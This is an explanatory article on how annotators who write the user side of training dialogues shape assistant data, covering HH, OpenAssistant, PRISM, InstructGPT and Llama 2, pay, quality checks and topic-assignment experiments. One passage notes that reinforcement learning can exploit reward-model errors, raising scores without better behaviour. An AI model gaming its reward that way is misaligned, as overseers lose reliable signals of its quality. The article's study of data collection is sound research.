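# How annotators playing users shape the dialogues collected for assistant training

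## Who writes the user's side of a training conversation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that continue a text with likely next words. Their developers then train them further on conversations so that they answer requests. The user's half of these conversations is often written by annotators, people whom companies and research groups recruit, paid or as volunteers, to write messages to a model and produce training data. The requests annotators think of, and how they carry on after the first answer, therefore become part of what the assistant is trained on.

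Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, described one annotator, a woman in Texas he calls Anna, whose job was to talk all day with Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. She found the job through Remotasks, a website that hands out work for the data company Scale AI. Sparrow returned two replies to each message she typed, and she picked the better one and wrote a short explanation before typing the next message. She had talked with it about science-fiction novels, mathematical paradoxes, children's riddles and TV shows. On days when she had no idea what to ask, she took topics from a notebook. It held about two pages of topics she had googled, which she thought might last her seven hours.

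### From the chat window to the assistant

Anna's routine is common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the version Anthropic used for an early assistant. An annotator writes a message asking for help with any task that can be done through text. The annotator then sees two replies and picks the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continues from there. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, and the opening prompt is the first user message of the conversation.

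Each pick produces a preference comparison, which consists of the conversation so far, two candidate replies, and a mark on the better one. A conversation in Anthropic's collection typically produced about four comparisons. Annotators could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

An assistant in training produces far more replies than people could judge one by one, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model). It takes a conversation with a reply at the end and returns a single number. Training adjusts those numbers until the gap between two of them predicts which reply an annotator would choose. If reply A scores r_A and reply B scores r_B, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is

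P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises reply A's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These percentages predict which reply people in the annotators' position would pick. They reflect whether a reply solved anyone's problem only as far as the annotators could tell.

The assistant itself is trained last. Anthropic's team took the prompts from the comparison data, meaning each conversation up to the point where a reply was due, and had the assistant write a new reply to each. The reward model scored the replies, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, made high-scoring replies more likely. To keep the training stable, the team subtracted a very small penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Many developers add a stage before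 the reward model and reinforcement learning. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) summarises this recipe, in which people first write demonstrations of good replies for the model to imitate. With or without this stage, the training needs requests to reply to.

The messages annotators write as users affect both the reward model, which is trained only on comparisons from conversations an annotator began, and the reinforcement learning, which reuses the same prompts. To get more prompts, Anthropic showed a large language model about ten good human queries at a time and had it write similar ones. About 369,000 of these went into training alongside 137,000 prompts from the annotators' own conversations. The language model therefore wrote nearly three quarters of the prompts, though presumably they stayed close to the human examples.

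If no annotator ever writes as a tenant in a dispute with a landlord, the reward model will still score a reply to that tenant, as it scores any reply, but the score may be unreliable. Bai and colleagues did not expect their reward model to agree with people on dialogues quite different from those their annotators had produced. They also pointed out that reinforcement learning can exploit any such failure, raising the score without improving the behaviour.

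People still do this work, though it has changed since then. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a 2026 feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows Katya, a former content marketer who took a job with the data company Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people made up examples of questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and a long list of criteria for what made it ideal, and one such task took hours. A list like this lets a developer grade answers where no automatic test exists. The task differs from Anna's, which was to choose between two replies, but the user's question is still invented. OpenAI also has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and some were fired for using AI to do the work, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

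### Had, invented or assigned

A user message can start from a need the writer has, a need the writer invents, or a topic or role that someone else assigns. A request for help with an email shows how much these cases differ. The people in this example are made up, but the assignment is real.

A tenant has written her landlord a third, angry email about her leaking ceiling. Before sending it, she pastes it into an assistant and asks for something firmer and less rude. She knows that he ignored two earlier letters, that her lease runs out in March, and that she would like to stay, but she will type only some of this. She puts in effort only where it helps her, so her message may be six words of instruction on top of four hundred words of pasted text. She also has a stake in the result, because the landlord will read it. If the reply is too apologetic, she notices and writes back that the apology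 has to go. She stops when the email is fit to send or when she loses patience and writes it herself.

An annotator playing a user may remember that people ask for help with emails, but she has no landlord to write to and no draft to improve. She might type "Write a polite email to my landlord about a leak", because composing the angry draft a real user might paste in would take her another ten minutes, and the task doesn't require it. She has to make up any further context. When the two replies arrive, she can judge their tone and grammar and whether they mention the leak, but not whether either would get the ceiling fixed, and nothing happens to her if she picks the wrong one. To write a second message, she then has to invent a dissatisfaction she doesn't feel.

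The assigned version is based on a real list of things to try that Anthropic sent its regular annotators. One suggestion was to ask the model to make an angry email full of curse words friendly. An annotator who follows it doesn't have to think of a subject, but she still has to supply the email. She may well include more swearing than the tenant would, since the swearing is the point of the request. Anthropic wanted requests that look bad, to help separate helpfulness from harmlessness in the data. The researchers set the purpose of the message, and the annotator thinks of a plausible occasion for it.

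Some tasks assign annotators a whole role. In Anthropic's red-teaming task (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults), annotators had to get the model to behave badly. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that one. Other tasks assign less. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), paid participants chose one of three types of conversation before they typed anything. The unguided type let them ask about anything ("It is up to you!"). The second type called for a topic that was important to them or representative of their values, and the third for one on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. The two guided types left participants to find a specific topic of the assigned kind, and even those who chose the unguided type had to come up with something, because they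 were there to do a task.

A question that someone once wanted answered can also be a convenient way for an annotator to fill a task. Another annotator in Dzieza's article, who was free to talk about whatever she liked, often typed in things that had come up with her seven-year-old daughter, such as what the largest dinosaur was.

Whether users are paid also doesn't determine whether they invent their requests. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected conversations from a free public website that did not pay its visitors. Part of the site is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor can send the same message to two anonymous models and compare the answers, and the team attracted visitors by regularly publishing rankings of the models. Some visitors surely came with work to do. Others probably came to see which model was better and had to invent a test question, much as Anna did.

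Assistant developers also use messages from people with real needs. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Katya's second assignment at Mercor apparently involved such messages. She rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Unlike Anna, who knew what she had meant by her question, Katya had to infer from the text what each user wanted before rating whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone.

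### The datasets

Companies publish little of this material, so research on the subject leans on a handful of open collections. In four of them annotators wrote the user's messages:

- HH, short for "helpful and harmless", is Anthropic's 2022 collection, in which annotators either asked a model for help or tried to provoke it, and picked a reply at every turn.
- OpenAssistant is the work of more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote the user's messages and the assistant's replies and ranked the replies.
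- Dolly is a set of 15,011 single-turn items with prompts by experts, as Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe it.
- PRISM holds 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 paid participants, who were born in 75 countries and also filled in a survey about themselves.

The other two are real-use logs, records of conversations begun by people whom nobody paid to write them:

- LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations with 25 models, which visitors to the free website held between April and August 2023.
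- WildChat contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, whose writers got free access in return for agreeing to share the transcripts.

The collection procedure varies by dataset. In HH, a single annotator wrote the opening prompt, judged the replies and wrote the user messages that followed. PRISM participants also did all three. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale, and the top-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies per turn. PRISM data are still used, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on fitting models to individual people.

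OpenAssistant split the writing of conversations into small, separate tasks on its website, such as creating a prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the "prompter" (the project's name for the user's role) or ranking replies. The person who writes the third message of a conversation may not have seen the first before starting the task. If they neither had the original need nor invented it, they have to guess what the first writer would have wanted next. The project asked these volunteers for diversity, and its examples of a suitable reply include changing the direction of the conversation altogether.

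The people in the two logs chose a particular free website in a particular year, so they don't represent all assistant users either.

### Prompt distribution and mismatch

The prompt distribution of a dataset, or of an assistant in use, is how often each kind of request occurs. Measuring it means sorting the prompts into kinds and calculating each kind's share, so the result depends on how they are sorted. A coarse scheme puts the tenant's email and the annotator's email together under "writing help", while a finer one that also records whether the writer pasted in a text, and how much background came with it, separates them. Later messages have a distribution too. A collection may have the right share of emails among its opening prompts but hardly any second messages like the tenant's request to take the apology out.

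A mismatch is a difference between the distribution of prompts in the training data and the distribution the deployed assistant receives. An invented example shows why it might matter. Suppose requests for emails make up 2% of the annotators' prompts but 20% of the users'. Because the reward model had few emails to learn from, it picks the reply people would prefer on only 55% of these requests, compared with 75% of other prompts. A developer who tests it on held-out annotator data would see an accuracy of 74.6%, which barely reveals the weakness. On the users' prompts its accuracy would be 71%, and people who wanted an email would be the most affected.

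A mismatch isn't necessarily harmful. If the qualities that make a good answer about dinosaurs also make a good email, the reward model may score emails well after seeing hardly any, and the 55% in the example would be closer to 75%. Some mismatches are deliberate. About 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected come from annotators trying to make the model misbehave. A developer may want far more of these than ordinary use would supply, because the assistant has to handle dangerous requests well even when they are rare.

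## What collection records show about instructions, pay and workers

An annotator who has to invent a request will be guided by the conditions of her job, such as a list of topics, a rule against repeating herself, or a fee that is the same for quick and slow questions. Collectors often describe these conditions when they publish a dataset, but they much less often measure how the conditions affected the requests. Anthropic is unusually candid about both in its account of how it collected HH in 2022.

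### How Anthropic found and kept its annotators

Anthropic first recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. It invited workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which goes to people with a strong record on the site. The team also tried the general and international MTurk workforces and thought their data was considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

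About 20 annotators had produced about 80% of the data, and Bai and colleagues assessed these people instead of everyone. The researchers read their conversations, looking mainly for sophistication and variety, which they could judge quickly by eye. Annotators who did well became "select" workers. The team worked with them throughout the project, messaging them daily on Slack, a workplace chat program, and discussing difficult cases. It banned a few others whose data were very poor. It also hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, after similarly light vetting. The select group came to about 30 people, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, and regularly received the high-priority tasks. A larger pool of MTurk workers received tasks less regularly, mainly for red-teaming.

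The team looked at conversations because it guessed that annotators who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge replies well. When Anthropic's researchers made some of the same choices, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The 63% is an average across good and poor writers, so it doesn't show whether the guess was right.

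Selecting people this way probably affected the requests too. In a spot-check, someone who mostly asked how to spell words would have looked less sophisticated than someone who asked for a sonnet about tax law, even if users ask about spelling far more often.

Anthropic also discouraged repetition. Bai and colleagues suspected that, as a side effect, people who had done the task many times might have drifted towards more esoteric requests. An annotator who has used up common requests, such as emails and recipes, may well think of something stranger next. The researchers raised this as a caveat about their own results and did not measure it. The models improved during the project, but the group of annotators also changed, so some of the improvement in later conversations may have come from the annotators.

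### What a flat fee rewards

MTurk workers earned a fee per task, and Bai and colleagues wrote that this pay structure "incentivized quicker conversations". They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay, which Anthropic could easily offer freelancers on Upwork.

A flat fee per dialogue can give annotators a strong incentive to work quickly. Suppose a company pays $2 per dialogue, whatever its length. An annotator who spends 6 minutes on each dialogue earns $20 an hour. If she spends one more minute thinking, she earns about $17 an hour, and if she spends 15 minutes on each, she earns $8. The company would have to pay $5 for each 15-minute dialogue to bring her back to $20 an hour. This example assumes that another task is always waiting, that she loses no time between tasks, and that the company accepts every dialogue and pays no bonuses.

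An annotator paid a flat fee can save time by typing less, asking something whose answers are easy to compare, or reusing an idea that worked before. A question about the largest dinosaur takes seconds to type, and its answers take little time to judge. A tenant's request about her landlord might cost the annotator most of an hour's earnings if she first has to write a four-hundred-word angry email. A flat fee therefore favours short, easy and repeated requests, even where the instructions ask for the opposite. How far annotators respond to this incentive is a separate matter, since they may also enjoy the work, take pride in it or worry about losing it.

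Anthropic reduced the incentive to rush. It tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage and raised the fee when annotators pointed out that some models were slow to respond. MTurk workers who ran into technical problems frequently got bonuses. These adjustments made up for software delays, but an annotator who took longer because she asked a hard question would still have earned less per hour unless the fee rose for that too.

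MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's weekly comparisons, and Upwork freelancers supplied the rest. The two halves of the group were similar in size, so the average MTurk worker must have produced about four to six times as much as the average Upwork freelancer. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the pay structure and partly to MTurk workers choosing to take on more tasks. These figures don't show whether MTurk workers worked faster or longer, and neither would prove that their requests were easier. But MTurk supplied about 80% of the whole HH collection, so most of it came from people who had a reason to be quick.

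Annotators paid by the hour have no reason to hurry, but they still have to think of things to talk about. Someone who talks to a chatbot for seven hours a day, as Anna did, needs a notebook of topics.

### How many authors a dataset has

A dataset with 143 contributors can have far fewer voices than that if some of them write most of it. One way to express this is the effective number of authors. If author 1 wrote a share p_1 of the dialogues, author 2 a share p_2, and so on, then

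effective number = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two dialogues drawn at random come from the same person. If 50 authors each write the same number of dialogues, that chance is 1 in 50 and the formula gives 50. If some authors write more than others, the formula gives the number of equally prolific authors that would produce the same chance.

For HH, suppose that 20 annotators each wrote 4% of the dialogues, making up 80% of the total, and that 123 others each wrote about 0.16%, making up the remaining 20%. The squares of the 20 large shares add up to 0.032, and those of the 123 small shares add up to about 0.0003. One divided by the sum of these, 0.0323, is about 31.

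The calculation assumes equal shares and 123 occasional authors. The figure of 123 is the number of Anthropic annotators who answered a survey, 143, minus the 20 prolific ones. The number who wrote dialogues may be different, but that hardly affects the result, because even an unlimited number of occasional authors would raise it only to 31.25. How the prolific 20 divided their work matters much more. If one of them wrote 20% of the dialogues and the other 19 shared 60% equally, the effective number would fall to about 17. The calculation also applies the 80% figure to the entire project, though Bai and colleagues mention it as the basis for choosing their select workers, and they later hired more people.

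HH contains about 40,000 conversations, assuming about four comparisons per conversation. On the same assumptions, each of the 20 workers would have started about 1,600 of them. Few people have 1,600 different things to ask a chatbot, so one worker's interests, such as gardening or a favourite television series, could easily become a visible part of the dataset.

OpenAssistant recruited far more people, but Kilcher and colleagues also found that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. They warned that the data would probably overrepresent the interests of the most active contributors. In their survey, 89% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. HH's annotators included about as many women as men, but they were mostly white Americans.

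One remedy is to cap how much each contributor supplies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained mostly on prompts its customers had typed. The team kept at most about 200 prompts from any one customer organisation. It could discard the rest without much loss, but a company that pays for every dialogue has less reason to turn down its most productive annotators.

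### Why agreement scores can punish hard topics

To check annotators' work, companies that buy annotations commonly have researchers carefully label a small set of items, mix those items into everyone's work, and see whose labels match theirs. Companies may also have several annotators label the same item to see who often disagrees with the rest.

Neither check suits a job in which everybody writes a different conversation. Anthropic tried having annotators review one another's dialogues, judging the same pairs of replies as the author and rating the conversation as a whole. Agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, and authors who frequently discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores.

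Suppose, with invented numbers, that two annotators judge equally well. Reviewers agree with both of them on 80% of comparisons about easy topics and 60% of comparisons about hard ones. The first annotator asks about easy topics 90% of the time and scores 78% overall. The second asks about them 30% of the time and scores 66%. A company that requires 70% agreement would dismiss the second annotator only for asking about hard topics more often. The annotators who remain may well learn to choose easy topics.

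The quality of the replies also affects annotators' ratings. Anthropic kept updating the models in the chat window, so scores from different weeks weren't comparable. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its own chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators agreed more often when two replies clearly differed than when they were close. As the model improved, annotators marked far more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure", so those who joined late would have had closer replies to compare.

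Anthropic also considered scoring people on how well they reviewed others' dialogues, but these scores didn't match its own spot-checks of their writing. It ended up without sophisticated quality controls. A company that tied pay or further work to agreement would add to the pressure a flat fee creates to choose easy topics, because they would be safer as well as quicker.

A fixed entrance test avoids the unfairness, since all candidates judge the same material. Meta gave its candidates four tests, which covered grammar, reading comprehension, writing style, sensitive topics, ranking answers, and writing replies to prompts that Meta supplied. On one test, candidates had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. OpenAI chose the annotators for InstructGPT by their agreement with researchers on sensitive content and on rankings, by their replies to sensitive prompts,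 and by which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. A company can use these criteria to find people who can answer and judge, but they are little help in finding people who can think of a believable request, which Anthropic's spot-checks came closer to examining.

### What collectors ask annotators to write

Anthropic's basic instruction was to ask for help with any text-based task, so annotators could choose what to request. The longer instructions were mainly about how to judge replies, including warnings not to reward a model for making up websites or claiming to have pets.

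The suggestion about making an angry email friendly came from a Slack message the team sent its select workers partway through the project. The message also gave other ideas for more advanced conversations. Workers could paste in a Wikipedia article and ask questions about it, or have the model summarise a text in exactly two bullet points. They could ask for an unusually short or long answer and reward the model for complying, or have it write something one paragraph at a time. For red-teaming, the team suggested questions with a false premise, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta.

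Some of this probably brought the dialogues closer to ordinary use, where people do paste in documents and ask for changes. The question about machine screws, however, tested whether the model would contradict a user, and someone making dinner would have no reason to ask it. Both kinds of request entered the data in the same form. If a researcher later finds many requests for exactly two bullet points in HH, one Slack message may be the cause.

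OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid and had more detailed guidelines. They were told to ask questions that reflected real-life situations and needs, or that they might put to a search engine or a specialist. They were also told to vary the phrasing, politeness and amount of context, and to mix straightforward questions with ones that have no clear answer. They were told not to submit prompts that resembled their earlier ones, contained typos or lacked a clear request.

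Some of these rules can conflict, since real needs repeat and people in a hurry make typos. The guidelines also encouraged requests that call for lateral thinking or specialised knowledge. Other volunteers reviewed each opening prompt and could rate it on a scale from "ordinary" to "creative", which the guidelines explained partly in terms of how unlikely the question was. The ratings were labels for later analysis, and a prompt didn't need a high one to be accepted, but volunteers who had read the explanation knew that unlikely questions counted as creative.

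The project rewarded volunteers with points and leaderboards instead of wages. Volunteers earned more points for writing a reply as the assistant than for writing a prompt, because replies took more effort, and part of the points depended on how others rated the result. Despite the lower reward, so many volunteers wrote prompts that the project had to hold a lottery. When the team released the data, 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. Many people are apparently willing to think of one question without pay, which is a different task from thinking of 1,600.

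The models OpenAI already offered could not yet follow instructions well, so customers seldom wrote their requests as instructions. To train the first version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked annotators to write three kinds of prompt. For "plain" prompts, annotators came up with any task, while keeping the tasks diverse. "Few-shot" prompts combined an instruction with worked examples, such as an instruction to judge the sentiment of a tweet together with several tweets and their correct labels. "User-based" prompts drew on the purposes people had given when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. One annotator rewrote these purposes as vague, general tasks to protect the applicants' privacy, and other annotators made up prompts to fit them.

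With the few-shot format, the team could turn one instruction with ten worked examples into ten prompts, each using one example as the question and the other nine as context. Of the prompts used to train InstructGPT on demonstrations, 11,295 came from annotators and 1,430 from customers, but many of the annotators' prompts were variations on the same idea. The annotators' prompts were also longer, averaging 437 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) compared with 153 for the customers'. HH's user messages are short by comparison, so the length of annotators' prompts depends a good deal on the form they are given to fill in.

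The later stages of InstructGPT's training relied more on customers' prompts, which made up about four fifths of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

Data companies now offer such rules ready-made. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template for clients using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives annotators topics in their own field of expertise. Under the template, prompts should be clear and concise, with correct spelling and grammar, an evident purpose and any context the model needs. They should also be open-ended, not yes/no questions or overly specific ones. A real project may use different rules.

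The template makes sense for comparing replies, since a bare "yes" gives annotators little to rank and a misspelled prompt might leave them arguing over what it meant. But if the tenant types "can he keep my depositt if i leave in march", she breaks several of the rules, because her question is narrow, has a yes/no form, contains a typo and doesn't say who "he" is. Assistant training that used only prompts following the template would include few questions like hers. The model might still answer her well, because language models are trained on plenty of careless writing before any annotator gets involved.

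### Contractors in 2025 and 2026

The workforce has become more specialised. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), Scale AI once relied on many contractors for basic labelling of text and images, and gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. A nurse can write and judge questions about medication that most MTurk workers could not, but she is likely to phrase them as a nurse would and to mention different things than a worried parent asking about the same drug.

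Katya, the former content marketer who wrote example questions for Mercor, first saw the company's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, but found it suspicious and closed the page. She applied a few weeks later, still out of work, after receiving a message inviting her to. According to 凤凰网, she had to install monitoring software on her computer, and reviewers checked her and her colleagues' work. Nobody told her what the project was for or whose model she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client". She had to imagine what users might ask without knowing whether they were schoolchildren, programmers or bank customers. The project stopped after two days and never resumed. Hourly pay gives workers like her less reason to rush than a flat fee would. Work that can end suddenly may give them other reasons to write cautiously, though her story doesn't show that it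 changed what anyone wrote.

Annotators may also be tempted to have a chatbot invent the requests. OpenAssistant banned volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's output and deleted their contributions, and Cox reported that OpenAI has fired contractors for using AI to do their training work. An annotator who struggles to think of her next question can get fifty from a chatbot in a minute, and a company would find it hard to tell that some of them were AI-written.

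OpenAI has also asked contractors for real requests from past work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes how the company and its partner Handshake AI wanted files from actual jobs, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code. Contractors were to include the original request, for instance a manager's instruction, and the finished work, so they didn't have to invent a need. The selection is still far from neutral, because the companies preferred complex, time-consuming tasks. This preference would exclude quick tasks such as writing a two-line email, however often people ask assistants for them.

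In other projects, annotators write no prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of preference comparisons, took its prompts from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. It sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, so it too controlled the mixture. Annotators only compared the replies. Contractors for commercial products do similar work. An annotator named Partika told Nieman Lab that she mostly rates replies in real, anonymised chats with products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. She works on the platform Outlier, where most of her projects average $17–20 an hour. Using real requests can expose users' private information, a risk that invented details avoid. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reported that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI came across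 users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

Meta's work on Llama 2 comes closest to measuring how an instruction affects prompt difficulty. Meta told its annotators to start with relatively simple prompts and gradually move to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. To check whether the prompts got harder, the team had models answer prompts from each weekly batch and scored the answers with a reward model. The median and best scores fell over time, which the team took as a sign that later prompts were harder on average.

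The lengths of the dialogues tell a less clear story. These figures come from four of Meta's 14 weekly batches and combine helpfulness and safety data:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 25.2 | 159.3 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 46.7 | 163.1 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 31.3 | 214.8 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 258.9 |

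Replies grew by more than 60% between the first batch and the last. Prompts were longest in the middle of the collection and ended about six tokens longer than they began. The number of turns ended roughly where it started, although the team was deliberately collecting more conversations with several turns. Annotators could well have asked harder questions in about as many words, since a hard request can be as short as "Prove that there are infinitely many primes." But the scores may also have fallen because the reward model gave lower scores to replies to unfamiliar requests. Meta was adding annotators throughout, and no comparison group kept writing simple prompts, so the changes can't all be attributed to the instruction.

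Meta continued this approach with its next model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes making prompts more complex after each round in areas where the model lagged. Prompts and replies were both longer on average than for Llama 2. Because this method targets the model's weaknesses, it will by design move the training data away from what users ask if they mostly ask for things the model already does well.

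The evidence on repetition is weaker. In OpenAssistant's survey, 41% of 270 respondents agreed that the tasks were repetitive and 21% disagreed, but those tasks included ranking and labelling. Some of the 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT also found the work repetitive. Neither survey measured how often people reused their own requests, and people can find a task repetitive even when they write something new each time.

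A direct test of pay wouldn't be difficult to design. A company could randomly assign annotators to a flat fee or an hourly wage, give them the same model and instructions, and record who wrote each prompt. It could then compare how long annotators spent, how closely each request resembled the same person's earlier ones, and how often a good model failed to answer. HH's two groups don't allow this comparison because their members came from different marketplaces and chose how much work to take on.

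## Experiments that assign a topic or a role

Researchers can study the effect of a request more easily than the effect of pay, because they can ask the same person for different things. Kirk and colleagues did this when they collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 participants on Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies, and paid them £9 an hour for a survey and a set of conversations that took 70 minutes on average.

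### PRISM's three instructions

Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two "unguided" ones on any subject, two "values guided" ones on something important to them, and two "controversy guided" ones on something that divides people around them. For the values guided conversations, the researchers suggested work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture. Participants could take the types in any order. Not everyone ended up with two of each, perhaps because the screen showed only the total number of conversations. The dataset has 3,113 unguided, 2,460 values guided and 2,438 controversy guided conversations.

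The researchers grouped the opening prompts by meaning to see what people had asked about. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. They then compressed each list to 20 numbers and used a program to find dense groups of at least 80 prompts. This produced 22 groups containing about 70% of the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo named the groups, and the researchers checked the names.

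The topics differed a great deal between instructions. Participants were more likely to ask about recipes, travel and popular culture when they could ask about anything. Under the controversy instruction, they wrote more prompts about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the Israel–Palestine conflict, which was in the news at the time. Under the values instruction, they wrote more about relationships, job search and religion. These closely match the instruction's first few suggestions, so participants may have been following the examples as much as consulting their values. Only climate change had no significant link to the instruction.

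Kirk and colleagues then fitted a regression for each topic, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of who was writing. In simplified form,

probability of the topic = baseline + instruction + gender + age + region of birth + ethnicity + religion

The baseline is the probability that a White, non-religious man aged 18 to 24, born in the United States, writes about a given topic in an unguided prompt. The other terms adjust this probability for each difference in the writer or the instruction. If the controversy term for abortion were 0.05, the controversy instruction would raise the chance of a prompt about abortion by five percentage points.

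The 22 regressions contain 682 such terms. Of the 44 that concern the instruction, 37 (84%) were statistically significant at the 99% level, compared with 73 of the 638 that concern identity (11%). Chance alone would produce about six significant identity terms and probably none for the instruction. Both therefore seem to matter, and the instruction seems to matter more. However, the comparison somewhat favours the instruction, because each instruction covers about a third of the conversations, while some identity groups are so small that the same effect is harder to detect.

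Together the terms explain 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, ranging from 0.8% for conversations about AI to 11% for managing relationships. The instruction can matter a lot even when this share is small, because the measure is bound to be low for rare topics. For example, abortion accounts for 2% of the opening prompts. If all of these had come from controversy guided conversations, abortion would come up only under that instruction. The instruction would still explain only about 5% of the variation, because 93% of controversy guided conversations would be about something else.

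The design may also have exaggerated the differences. A participant who knew she would need two controversial subjects might have saved abortion for those and asked about recipes when she had a free choice. Participants could also think of a question first and then choose the type that suited it. Kirk and colleagues attribute the differences to the instructions. They are probably mostly right, because a participant with nothing controversial in mind still had to find two such subjects.

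### What people ask when they may ask anything

Even PRISM's unguided conversations were part of a paid task, and they may leave out some of the ways participants normally used language models. In the survey, 37% of the 1,253 participants who had used language models before said they used them to draft, edit or brainstorm for work, and 27% for technical or programming help. None of the 22 topics is about programming or editing a document.

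Some prompts of this kind may be among the ungrouped 30%, and the survey asked what people used models for, not how often. The researchers had also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which may have discouraged participants from trying longer tasks. But even people who may ask about anything have little reason to ask for help with a broken spreadsheet if they don't have one at the time.

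Many participants asked for the model's opinion. The most common three-word sequence in their messages was "do you think", which appeared more than 5,000 times. At least two opening prompts were fragments of the instructions, including "talk to the model about something important".

### A month of assigned conversations

In a later experiment, each person received only one kind of task. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran it to find out how using ChatGPT affects loneliness and emotional dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the trial, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the details. The team recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to hold a conversation of at least five minutes every day for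 28 days. The 981 who completed the study received $100 each.

The team randomly assigned each person one of three tasks and one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). People with the personal task got a new prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." People with the non-personal task got daily prompts too, on subjects such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. People with the open-ended task chose their own subjects. Each of the nine combinations still had at least 99 people at the end, so dropout does not seem to have been much higher for any one task.

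Topics largely followed the assignment. The researchers had one model summarise each conversation in a sentence and another sort the summaries into 15 categories. The personal conversations were mostly emotional support, small talk and advice, while people with the non-personal task mostly wanted explanations, ideas and advice. Participants had a prompt to start from each day, so this mainly confirms that they followed instructions. Automatic classifiers also found emotional cues more often in messages from people with the personal task, though the wording of the assigned prompts may partly explain this.

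Participants who chose their own subjects talked for an average of 6.02 minutes a day, compared with 5.12 minutes for the personal task and 4.92 for the non-personal one. People with an assigned subject stopped at about the required five minutes. Everyone who finished was paid the same, so talking longer earned them nothing extra, much as with a flat fee per dialogue. A small number of participants went far beyond the minimum. Among the tenth of participants with the heaviest use, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no assigned subject.

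Phang and colleagues warn that assigned tasks and voices may lead to unnatural use, because people have to discuss things that hardly interest them. In their sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In their trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice users showed more of these cues. They suggest that people looking for an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If so, a company that assigned annotators to talk to its voice assistant would collect conversations much less emotional than those of its users, however well it wrote the instructions.

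How researchers describe a model can change the messages people send it, even when the task stays the same. In the experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), each participant heard the model oversold, undersold or described accurately. When making up acronyms, people who had heard it oversold sent the most messages and the shortest ones. Those who had heard it undersold sent fewer, longer messages and worked with the model more collaboratively. The differences were weaker on two other tasks, image generation and writing outreach messages, where the result depended less on what the user typed. A company that praises its model to annotators may therefore get shorter prompts for some kinds of work.

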